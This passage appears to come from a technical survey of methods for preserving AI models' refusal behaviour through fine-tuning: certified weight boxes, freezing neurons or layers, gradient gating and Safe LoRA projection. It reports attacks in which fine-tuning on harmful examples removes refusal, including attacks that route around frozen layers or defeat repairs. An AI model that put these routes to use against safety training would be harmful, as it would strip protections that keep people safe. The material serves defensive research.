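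The certificate averages each example's worst case over the whole box, so one application of Hoeffding's inequality covers every weight setting in the box, wherever later training ends up within it. But the sample must be independent of the box. The paper's text calls for held-out examples, whereas its published algorithm passes each task's training data to the search that fits the box. A box has at least as many adjustable widths as the network has weights, so it can easily fit the peculiarities of those examples. The certificate then still holds for the examples used, but the margin of 0.039 no longer extends the guarantee to new ones.

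Fitting the box on one set of examples and certifying it on another would fix this. The margin must also allow for choosing among several boxes. The paper's language experiments ran 700 search steps and saved a box every 20, giving up to 35 boxes. With 1,000 fresh examples, 95% confidence in all of them at once would require a margin of 0.057. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) handles a related problem correctly. It bounds how much a trained model can change when someone alters some of the training data. When it estimates this bound from data, it uses an independent sample and accounts for the extra probability of error.

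*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) certifies, without sampling inputs, that an edit to a network removes or preserves a skill for every input in a continuous region. But the certificate applies only to one fixed network, so a developer has to compute it again after each weight change.

### Digits, photographs and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested their boxes on five pairs of handwritten digits, training every layer of a network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. They plot their certified accuracies without giving exact figures. Over 100 runs, the method performed about as well as established methods when the network had to choose among all ten digits, and it also gave a lower limit on accuracy. Its certified ranges were less prone to collapse than InterContiNet's. Learning two digit-recognition tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and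 15 for EWC.

For CIFAR-10, they trained a whole ResNet18 image network on the first pair of classes and then updated only its final linear layer (an appendix describes this part as a small multilayer classifier). When the network had to tell animals from vehicles without being given the class pair, its measured accuracy was consistently higher than that of the other methods. Its certified accuracy was lower than their measured accuracy. This is normal for a worst-case bound, but anyone who needs the guarantee has to plan around the lower certified figure.

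The text experiments also trained a single linear layer. Five embedding models, including OpenAI's 3-large, turned each text into a list of numbers, and their weights stayed fixed. The layer first learned to detect toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset. The researchers computed a box around its weights, then trained it on five other hate-speech datasets. In every case, the certificate guaranteed a nontrivial balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) on Jigsaw. Accuracy on the new datasets was sometimes slightly lower than without the box.

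A similar experiment took a classifier that labeled English reviews as negative, neutral or positive and trained it on other languages. It also produced nontrivial certificates. With several embedding models, accuracy on the new languages was about the same as an EWC baseline's and occasionally higher. However, the baseline used only Voyage-3 embeddings, so comparisons with the other models partly reflect differences between embeddings.

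These experiments succeed partly because a last linear layer is the easiest case. Its inputs are fixed and each class has its own weights, so interval bounds on a single example are exact. The bounds become loose only when averaged over examples, because each example may have its worst case at a different point in the box. None of the results shows that a useful certificate exists for all the weights of a language model, or for a behavior such as refusing harmful requests in generated text.

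If a company clips such a layer's weights on its own servers, a customer with hostile data can push the weights to the worst corner of the box but not outside it. The company should then rely on the certified accuracy, because the measured figures come from ordinary training data.

### Perfect memory and hardness

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, studied what a learner would need to avoid forgetting without giving up any possible solution. For each task, they consider the set of all weight settings that meet a chosen criterion, such as an error below some limit. An optimal learner must always end at a weight setting that belongs to the sets of all the tasks so far, for any sequence of tasks from a stated class.

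They prove that such a learner generally needs perfect memory. Two weight settings are equivalent if they pass exactly the same possible tasks. Perfect memory means that the learner's weights and stored information are enough to reconstruct at least one member of every group of equivalent settings that the past tasks still allow. In the small network with c = 0, every point on the curve ab = 6 satisfies f(1) = 6. A later task may require h(1) to be 4, 10 or any other nonzero value, and each value corresponds to a different point on the curve. A learner that remembers only the neighborhood of (2, 3) will fail most of these later tasks.

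The theorem assumes that everything the learner reconstructs satisfies all past tasks, that the reconstructed set never grows, and that for any weight setting, some sequence of tasks rules out everything not equivalent to it. The last assumption fails if future tasks are known to be similar, so the theorem doesn't imply that perfect memory is necessary in every practical case.

In their other theorem, Knoblauch and colleagues prove that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the sets of acceptable weights, or their intersections, can include every polytope (a shape with flat faces) or every tropical hypersurface (a kind of surface made of flat pieces). A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would efficiently solve every problem in the large class called NP. The proof relies on the fact that an optimal learner could tell whether two such sets overlap, which earlier results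 showed to be hard.

The polytope example is a linear model whose error on each training point must stay below a limit. Each limit is a linear inequality in the weights, and finding weights that satisfy them all is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. A learner that stores the inequalities therefore has no difficulty with this example. The argument is more plausible for neural networks, where the acceptable sets can be curved and disconnected.

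InterContiNet avoids the hardness by restricting its solutions to a box in weight space. The intersection of two boxes is another box, which takes two comparisons per weight to compute and two numbers per weight to store. But the learner is no longer optimal in Knoblauch and colleagues' sense, because it gives up every solution outside its box.

### Regions that are not boxes

Other shapes can leave more room. *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning* (2026) limits the distance R that the weights may move within a set of protected directions by requiring

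ER + ½HR² ≤ b

Here E bounds the first-order effect on old behavior, H is a proved bound on the curvature, and b is the largest change allowed. This limits how far a projected step can go, which orthogonal gradient descent does not do. In the small network, moving along (2, −3) makes E zero and H equal to 12/13. If f(1) may change by 0.4, R can be 0.93, which takes a from 2 to 2.52, compared with 2.07 for the largest centered box. Proving a value for H is difficult in a large network, and according to the paper, a guarantee for new inputs needs a separate certificate.

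Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured how far they could move a model's weights along directions that hardly affect its outputs. In digit classifiers, they found with 95% confidence that moving along at least 90% of such directions changed the outputs by less than 0.001 at every distance tested up to 0.316. This result applies to directions chosen at random, but the direction of training depends on the new data and may be one of the remaining directions.

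For a few behaviors, the safe region can be the whole weight space. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) presents a layer whose monotonic response follows from its form. A simpler example is f(x) = eᵃx, which increases with x for any value of a. Training cannot break such a guarantee, so there is no need to clip the weights. But the designer must build the behavior into the network's formula, and nobody knows how to do that for most behaviors of interest.

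### Larger and more complex systems

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies certified boxes to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. It assumes a finite world and a list of which actions are unsafe in each state. The certificate checks every state that has an unsafe action, so it has no sampling error. Suppose a state has m safe actions and the agent gives them a total probability above m/(m + 1). Then the most likely safe action has a probability above 1/(m + 1), and every unsafe action has a probability below 1/(m + 1). An agent that always takes its most likely action will therefore choose a safe one.

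The table shows averages over ten runs in two small grid worlds. The agent must avoid holes in Frozen Lake and poisoned apples in Poisoned Apple. The safety columns show safety on the old task.

| World | Method | Dangerous states handled safely | Safe episodes | Old-task reward | New-task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Before new training | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake | No constraint | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
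| Frozen Lake | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Before new training | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Poisoned Apple | No constraint | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

SafeAdapt preserved the certified behavior perfectly and learned the new tasks as well as unconstrained training did. But in Poisoned Apple, its reward on the old task fell by more than half because the certificate covered avoiding poison but didn't cover collecting good apples. The guarantee still held on larger Frozen Lake maps, though performance on the new task was modestly worse at 8 × 8. The method requires listing every dangerous state, which is possible in these worlds but not for the texts a language model might receive.

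In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) tested a certified ball on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. The ball covered 147,456 weights that LoRA added to the attention layers. The specification required perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, to stay below twice its starting value of 16.3. If perplexity changes by at most L per unit of distance, the safe radius is the gap between the starting value and the limit, divided by L. All 50 random changes inside the ball met the specification, but so did 92 of 100 outside it.

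Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five, so the guarantee depends on that estimate being high enough. Sampling random directions is a poor way to find the steepest one. For a function that is linear in 147,456 weights, the steepest slope is about √147,456 = 384 times the typical slope in a random direction, far more than a safety factor of five covers. Scrivens also capped the ball's radius at half the length of the weight vector, so the ball tested was much smaller than the formula allowed. This makes the tested ball safer in practice but doesn't prove the bound. The only guarantees Scrivens reports that don't rely on an estimated L are for 17,408 weights or fewer.

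## Freezing the neurons and layers that carry refusal

Freezing holds chosen weights fixed and lets the others change without limit, whereas a certified box lets every weight change within a small range. To protect refusal, a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests, a developer can find the weights that produce refusals and freeze them, but this works only if the remaining weights cannot change the output.

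### Exact preservation by separate routes

In some designs they can't. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, give each new task its own network, called a column, and freeze all the earlier columns. With one old column and one new one, layer i of the new column computes

nᵢ = ReLU(W nᵢ₋₁ + U oᵢ₋₁)

where n and o are the layer outputs in the new and old columns. The new column reads from the old one through U, but nothing flows back. The old column's output depends only on frozen weights, so it stays identical for every input, whatever the new data and however long the training. The proof involves no approximation and no sampling error.

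Freezing the earlier weights did not hurt performance on new tasks, although the network grows with every task. On altered versions of the game Pong, networks with two columns averaged 209% of the score of a network trained on the new version alone, compared with 181% for ordinary fine-tuning. On other Atari games, the figures were 132% and 133%.

*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) fits several tasks into one network of fixed size. After training on the first task, it sets the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer to zero, then briefly retrains and freezes the rest. Training on the next task changes only the zeroed weights, and the steps repeat. A stored mask records which weights each task uses, and the network runs each task with its mask applied. Biases and normalization statistics also stay fixed after the first round.

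The experiment started with an image classifier trained on ImageNet and added three tasks, zeroing 75% of the current task's weights each time. The table gives error rates for PackNet and three alternatives, including Learning without Forgetting, the output-matching method from the InterContiNet comparison.

| Task | New output layer only | Learning without Forgetting | PackNet | A separate network per task |
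|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4% | 39.2% | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Birds | 36.8% | 30.4% | 25.0% | 22.6% |
| Cars | 56.4% | 23.0% | 15.8% | 14.0% |
| Flowers | 20.5% | 15.2% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| Storage | 562 MB | 562 MB | 595 MB | 2,173 MB |

PackNet's error on ImageNet rose by 2.5 points, all from zeroing weights before the first new task, and adding the other three tasks did not change the error.

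Both methods require knowing which task an input belongs to. In the small network f(x) = (ab + c)x, with a = 2, b = 3 and c = 0, f(1) is 6. If a and b are frozen and c is trained on a new task that requires f(1) = 0, c becomes −6. If the program masks c when it runs the old task, f(1) is still exactly 6. Without the mask, f(1) is 0, even though a and b have not changed.

Harmful requests don't come labeled, so a company needs another way to choose which model handles each request. It could send every request to the original model first and pass it to the fine-tuned model only if the original doesn't refuse. This preserves the original model's decisions exactly, but it requires running two models, and someone who has downloaded the weights can skip the first step. The experiments below test freezing part of a single model and running the whole model on every request, which takes less computation.

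### Freezing individual weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights behind refusal in Llama 2 chat models. They call these weights neurons, but they score each entry of a weight matrix separately:

importance = |weight × gradient of the loss|

Each weight's score estimates, to first order, how much the loss would change if that weight were set to zero. The score was computed once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, and weights were selected if they ranked high on the first but not the second. Removing these weights, fewer than 3% of the total, raised the share of harmful requests that the 7B model failed to refuse from zero to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

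Next they froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. Because the instructions were harmless, this tested accidental loss of refusal. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse afterward.

| Share of the model's weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
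| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two-thirds of the model more than halved the damage from training on ten examples but made little difference with 100. The test covered one 2023 model, and any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a failure to refuse. Even so, it was early evidence that training can destroy refusal without changing the weights whose removal destroys it. Wei and colleagues, following another group's hypothesis, suggest that fine-tuning creates pathways around the original mechanism.

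### Evidence for alternative pathways

In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) tested this hypothesis on two multilingual models. Fine-tuning the models on 100 harmful examples in one language made them less safe in every language tested. To find the weights responsible, they multiplied each weight's change during the attack by the gradient of the loss and selected the 20% of weights with the largest products. They then took the attacked model's values for only those selected weights that mattered in every language and copied them into the original model.

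They next froze the located weights, repeated the attack and searched again. The table shows how often Qwen2-7B gave harmful answers when the attack used English examples.

| Version of the model | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| Fully attacked | 50.8% | 50.2% | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
| Original plus the located weights | 31.7% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
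| Original plus the weights located after freezing | 30.5% | 23.2% | 16.2% | 30.8% | 17.5% |

The table shows that changing either of two separate sets of weights can remove much of the model's refusal. Poppi and colleagues present this as confirmation, along with the finding that the second set does not overlap with the first. The lack of overlap adds no evidence because it follows from the method, in which a frozen weight doesn't change and so has a score of zero.

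Language models can regain a skill after neurons that support it are removed. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small language models to recognize names in text, removed the half of the neurons most associated with place names, and retrained the models. DistilBERT's F1 score for recognizing names fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then rose to 0.915 after two passes through the data. The share of neurons associated with place names was highest in the last layer before the removal and two layers earlier after retraining. The neurons that took over had often responded to similar concepts before.

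The result for DistilGPT2 was less clear. Removing the place-name neurons lowered its score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 0.219, so the method evidently did not find the neurons that mattered most for the task. The DistilBERT result still shows that a behavior isn't tied to the neurons that first produced it, at least when retraining rewards it directly.

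### Freezing whole layers

Layers are easier to freeze than scattered weights. In *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) examined how internal vectors vary from layer to layer and identified a few consecutive middle layers that are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. In Llama 3 8B, these are layers 6 to 12, counting from zero. Their defense freezes these layers and fine-tunes the rest of the model. It largely preserved refusal where full fine-tuning destroyed it, but their tests trained only on ordinary instructions or backdoor data (examples that train a hidden response to a trigger). The abstract of the 2025 conference version, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, describes the threat more broadly as fine-tuning attacks.

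In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested layer freezing against an attacker who knows which layers are frozen and trains the model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They used six models from four families, up to 100 harmful examples and three runs per setting. Most of the attacks trained LoRA additions to the attention layers. They counted a response as a refusal if it was fluent and contained a standard refusal phrase near the start. A separate model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether each response was unsafe.

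The attacked models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A simple classifier trained on the original Llama 3.1 8B's internal states separated the two with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.997 when applied to the attacked model. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Models that had never had safety training separated the requests almost as well. Recognizing harmful requests is therefore a different behavior from refusing them, and an attack can remove refusal while largely preserving recognition. This is a problem for a defense that selects layers to freeze by how well they distinguish malicious requests.

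Lee and colleagues used activation patching to find where refusal could be restored. They ran the original and attacked models on the same text and, at one layer, replaced the attacked model's internal state with the original's, both for the prompt and for each new word. The attacked model's later layers then continued from that state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate was at most 5% with patching at layer 12 and between 77% and 91% with patching at layer 15, compared with 92% to 96% in the original model. Lee and colleagues define the recovery point as the first tested layer where patching restores at least half as many refusals as patching at the last layer.

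If the attacked model can refuse when it receives the right state partway up, freezing everything up to that point might defend the model by guaranteeing that state. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama's 32 layers and a similar span in each of the other models, then repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. All six original models refused at least 91% of the harmful requests.

| Model | Frozen layers | Refusal after attack | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers, layers frozen | Recovery point, nothing frozen | Recovery point, layers frozen |
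|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 15 | 27–28 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 19 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 36–40 | 43 |

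Refusal disappeared in every model, and the recovery point moved above the frozen layers. Some of that move was inevitable, because the frozen layers are the same in both models and patching them changes nothing. But the distance is informative, since in Llama the recovery point jumped to ten layers above the frozen ones. When Lee and colleagues froze only layers 0 to 5, it stayed at layer 15.

The comparison between the two Llama attacks is the clearest demonstration of rerouting. The unrestricted attack also changed layers 18 to 31, but those layers could still produce refusals when they received the original state from below. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the upper layers always receive the original state for a given text, yet the model no longer refuses. The second attack must therefore have changed the upper layers differently. As the researchers froze more of the model, the total size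 of the weight change fell to 55% of its unrestricted value, while the average change in each unfrozen matrix rose to 157%. Patching in the opposite direction also supports this interpretation. Putting the restricted model's state into the original at layer 28 or above reduced refusal to zero, while a state from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left it at 70 to 85%.

The result doesn't depend on LoRA, since full fine-tuning of Llama with the same layers frozen also left refusal at 0 to 1%. Lee and colleagues then froze the layers that Li and colleagues had published for four other models. Refusal ended between 0 and 19%, and freezing the published layers didn't preserve refusal clearly better than freezing an equally wide band elsewhere in any of the four models. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' own results, which came from different training data, but it does limit them to accidental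 loss of refusal and the kinds of backdoor data they tested.

Lee and colleagues also tested a repair that, after training, removes the largest components of the weight change. An attacker who adapted to the repair defeated it on Llama.

### Where freezing did help

Freezing layers protected Llama's refusal only when there was little harmful data. With five harmful examples, freezing layers 0 to 17 kept the refusal rate at 91 to 96%, compared with 0 to 5% when nothing was frozen. Freezing the same number of layers at the top of the network kept it at only 16 to 24%, so the choice of layers mattered. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. OLMo 2 7B kept 95 to 98% of its refusals after 25 examples, but Tulu kept only 21 to 52% and Qwen 33 to 60%. The result for Yi was inconclusive because freezing the top layers protected refusal about as well.

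The most realistic test mixed harmful examples into a legitimate task, with 100 examples in total.

| Harmful share | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen | Refusal, same number frozen at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

The model also learned its task. With 5% harmful data, its loss on unseen answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56 with the layers frozen, and to between 1.44 and 1.53 without freezing. Freezing is useful protection for a customer whose data contain a few harmful examples by mistake. But all the mixtures had 100 examples, so the test can't separate the effect of the share of harmful examples from that of their number. Five harmful examples alone gave a similar result, which suggests that the number matters. If so, a dataset of 10,000 examples with the same 5% share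 would contain 500 harmful ones, far more than the freeze withstood.

Freezing also made the attacked models somewhat less harmful even when they no longer refused. The share of unsafe answers fell in all six models, while freezing other layers instead caused almost no drop. Across the six, the share of answers that Llama Guard rated safe despite containing no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. These answers were fluent, and two-thirds included a legal or ethical warning. One restated a request for a program to steal company data and then called it illegal. Counting refusal phrases misses such answers, so the measured loss depends partly on the behavior specification. If the specification is "gives no unsafe answer", freezing has a real but partial effect, since about nine in ten of Llama's answers were still unsafe.

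The two OLMo models were the main exceptions when almost everything was frozen. With only the last layer free, OLMo 2 7B still refused 66 to 73% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmful examples, and OLMo 2 13B refused 90 to 96% and gave no unsafe answers. With the last two layers free, they refused 33 to 50% and 71 to 78%, respectively. In the other four models, refusal fell to 13% or less in both cases, though Qwen gave unsafe answers at most 3% of the time. Nobody has explained why the OLMo models resist. The attacks used only one kind of training objective and at most 100 examples from one harmful collection, so a stronger attack might succeed even with only the last layer free.

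### Blocking gradients from harmful examples

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, try to stop harmful examples from training the model at all. They add a fixed component after the last layer. It lets harmless examples train the layers below as usual but blocks the gradient from harmful ones. In their setting, a developer releases most of the weights for anyone to train and protects this component by some other means.

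The component starts from the null-space idea in AlphaEdit. Let h be the row vector that leaves the last layer. The researchers collect these vectors for a set of harmful examples and build a symmetric matrix W so that hW = 0 for each of them. A new layer then computes

O(h) = (h W hᵀ) h

Every term in this layer's gradient contains hW or hWᵀ, so the gradient is zero for the collected examples. The layer also rescales h by s = h W hᵀ, so a second layer undoes the scaling. If y = sh, then y W yᵀ = s³, and dividing y by its cube root, s, gives back h.

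The two layers together return their input unchanged wherever s is positive, so their combined derivative there is the identity, and ordinary backpropagation through both wouldn't block any gradients. When s is exactly zero, the second layer can't recover h. The protection in the experiments therefore comes from an explicit gate in the training program, which sets the gradient to zero whenever ‖hW‖/‖h‖ is at or below a threshold and lets it through otherwise.

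Huang and colleagues set the threshold high enough to block every harmful example they had. They then trained the last five layers of each model on harmful data. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Harmful data | Before training | After, no defense | After, with the gate | Harmless examples the gate lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 4% | 100% |
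| Qwen3 14B | HarmBench | 5% | 29% | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen3 14B | BeaverTails | 7% | 21.5% | 7% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 4% | 37% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails | 3.5% | 78% | 3.5% | 69% |

The success rates with the gate are exactly the same before and after training, as one would expect if no gradient reached the trainable layers. For JailbreakBench and HarmBench, the attacker trained on the same 100 examples that the researchers had used to build the gate. For BeaverTails, the defender's reference data also covered the attacker's. The results therefore show that the gate blocks the examples it was built to block, but provide little evidence about new ones. Harmful examples left out of the construction tended to have lower ratios than harmless ones, so some of the protection should carry over. But Huang and colleagues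 warn that small changes in the form of the data can defeat the null-space condition, and that harmful examples that get through gradually distort the internal states the gate relies on.

The threat model is also narrow. It assumes an attacker with about 100 harmful examples and a single GPU, and it excludes anyone who deletes, bypasses, replaces or retrains the protected component. Huang and colleagues propose merging the component with neighboring computations to make it harder to remove, but they don't test whether this works. A company can easily keep the component in place on its own servers, because it runs the training program. For downloaded weights, the guarantee depends on the attacker leaving in place a rule that affects only training and isn't needed to run the model.

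### Locating a behavior and protecting it

Wei and colleagues' importance score for the small network's output is 2 × 3 = 6 for a, 3 × 2 = 6 for b, and 0 × 1 = 0 for c. These scores correctly describe how the network produces its output, since setting a or b to zero removes the output and deleting c changes nothing. But an attacker can still remove the output when a and b are frozen, by changing c to −6. The score misses this because it measures only the effect of deleting a weight, and an attacker can also give an unused weight a new value. Fisher information gives c an importance of 1, but a defense that froze only the highest-ranked weights would still pick a and b, at 9 and 4.

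Activation patching has a similar limitation. It finds a state from which the rest of the model can refuse, given its current weights. Freezing the layers below preserves that state but lets training change the layers that use it. Because every layer adds its result to the model's running representation, a later layer can add something that cancels the refusal signal, as c cancels ab.

Training can also bypass frozen layers by changing the layers below them, which alters the input they receive. When Lee and colleagues trained only the lowest four layers, 100 harmful examples cut refusal to between 0 and 32% in all six models, and at least half of the answers were unsafe. If only a middle band of layers is frozen, training can bypass it by changing the layers before or after it. Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier finding from knowledge editing that the layer where tracing locates a fact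 is not the best layer in which to edit it.

Progressive networks avoid the problem because the computation for the old task doesn't use the new weights. To guarantee that freezing layers preserves refusal, one would have to prove that the model still refuses whatever weights the unfrozen layers take. No such proof is possible for Llama 3.1 8B with layers 0 to 17 frozen, because Lee and colleagues found weights for the upper layers that remove refusal.

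## Projecting fine-tuning away from a safety subspace

Freezing protects particular weights, but a behavior such as refusal may depend on combinations of weights across many layers. Subspace defenses therefore protect directions in weight space, each of which can involve a small change to every weight. The developer estimates a few directions that matter for safety and removes the component along them from each fine-tuning update. The calculation is the same as in orthogonal gradient descent, with safety directions in place of an old task's gradients. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) proposes one such method and frames the goal as a constrained optimization problem in which the model should improve on the new task while keeping its existing behavior on harmful prompts.

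This projection can work without blocking too much useful training only if the directions that affect safety are mostly separate from those that useful training needs. It also requires that weights that start out moving in harmless directions don't later drift into harmful ones. Recent research casts doubt on both conditions, though the argument against the second has gaps.

### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, estimate a safety subspace without using any data. They take two published versions of a model: a base version that only predicts text, and a chat version that the developer has trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each weight matrix, they compute the difference

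V = W_chat − W_base

Safe LoRA calls V the alignment matrix and assumes that it captures safety. The method keeps the part of an update that lies in the subspace V spans and discards the rest, on the theory that changes resembling alignment training are safe. This is the reverse of removing safety directions, but both approaches assume that one can find a safety subspace in the weights.

The customer first fine-tunes the model with LoRA as usual, which adds a change ΔW to each chosen matrix. The program then computes CΔW, where

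C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

is the projection onto the subspace. If the cosine of the angle between ΔW and CΔW is below a threshold, the program replaces ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise it leaves ΔW alone. The threshold needs tuning for each model, and *SafeMERGE* (2025), which applied the method to several Llama and Qwen models, tried values from 0.1 to 1.0.

The formula fails when V is square and invertible, and a square matrix with no special structure is almost always invertible. In that case (VᵀV)⁻¹ equals V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹, so C is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing.

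Hsu and colleagues also give a faster formula, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It multiplies the update's component along each of V's singular directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the singular value for that direction, so it is not a true projection. If V has singular values 0.3 and 0.4, then ‖V‖ is 0.5 and the multipliers are 0.18 and 0.32, whereas a true projection would leave both components unchanged. With 4,096 singular values of 0.1 each, ‖V‖ is 6.4 and every multiplier is about 0.0016, so almost nothing remains of the update.

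The table shows results for Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 (safest) to 5. MT-Bench rates general answer quality from 1 to 10, and ROUGE measures how closely the model's summaries match reference summaries.

| Fine-tuning data | Method | Harmfulness | Harmful requests not refused | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original chat model | 1.06 | 3.0% | MT-Bench 6.31, ROUGE 34% |
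| 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 4.66 | 95.8% | MT-Bench 4.54 |
| 100 harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 1.06 | 3.0% | MT-Bench 6.34 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 2.63 | 45.5% | ROUGE 50.7% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 1.30 | 8.8% | ROUGE 49.8% |
| 50,098 Alpaca instructions | LoRA | 2.25 | 86.7% | MT-Bench 5.06 |
| 50,098 Alpaca instructions | Safe LoRA | 1.09 | 6.7% | MT-Bench 5.62 |

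In the test with only harmful examples, the program replaced the update in every matrix. The resulting model scored almost the same as the original on all three measures, as expected if the formula had removed nearly all of the fine-tuning. In the more informative dialogue test, the program replaced the updates in only seven matrices, about 11% of those that LoRA had changed. The model kept nearly all of its improvement at summarizing and most of its refusals. The method is useful protection when a legitimate dataset contains some harmful examples, even if it works mainly by shrinking the update in a few matrices.

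Adding safe examples to the fine-tuning data is a simpler defense, and it sometimes worked as well as Safe LoRA. With ten safe examples added to the 100 harmful ones, the model refused all but 1.2% of harmful requests, although its MT-Bench score fell to 5.74. Ten were too few for the much larger Alpaca dataset, and the model failed to refuse 80% of harmful requests. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how Safe LoRA works may be able to get around it.

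### Is safety separate from useful learning?

The alignment matrix contains everything that chat training changed, including the ability to follow instructions. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether the matrix's strongest singular directions are specific to safety. They fine-tuned each of five Llama and Qwen chat models, with about 1 to 7 billion weights, on 20,000 math problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. Then they kept only the part of each update that lay along either the strongest half of the matrix's singular directions or a random half.

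If the strongest directions affected safety and little else, keeping them should preserve much of the harm from training on harmful data but little of the benefit from training on math data. The table shows GSM8K accuracy after training on math data, and harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5 after training on harmful data.

| Model | Math accuracy, before → full update | Strongest half | Random half | Harmfulness, before → full update | Strongest half | Random half |
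|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 74% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 23% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |

The strongest half preserved more of both effects than a random half did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply the directions in which any training has a large effect. But the differences in math accuracy are only one or two points, about the size of the sampling error on a test with 1,319 questions. The differences in harmfulness are clearer. In Llama 2 7B, the strongest half preserved 52% of the increase, compared with 21% for the random half. These directions may therefore matter somewhat more for safety than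 for math, though they are far from specific to safety.

A more realistic test used 80% math problems and 20% harmful answers. Removing the strongest directions from the update lowered harmfulness and math accuracy together. Compared with removing random directions, it reduced math accuracy faster and harmfulness at about the same rate. So the projection did not selectively protect against the harmful part of the data.

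Another subspace might still work, so the researchers also compared the updates directly. They took the leading singular directions of two updates, as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, and computed

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Two lines at an angle of 60 degrees have an overlap of 0.25.

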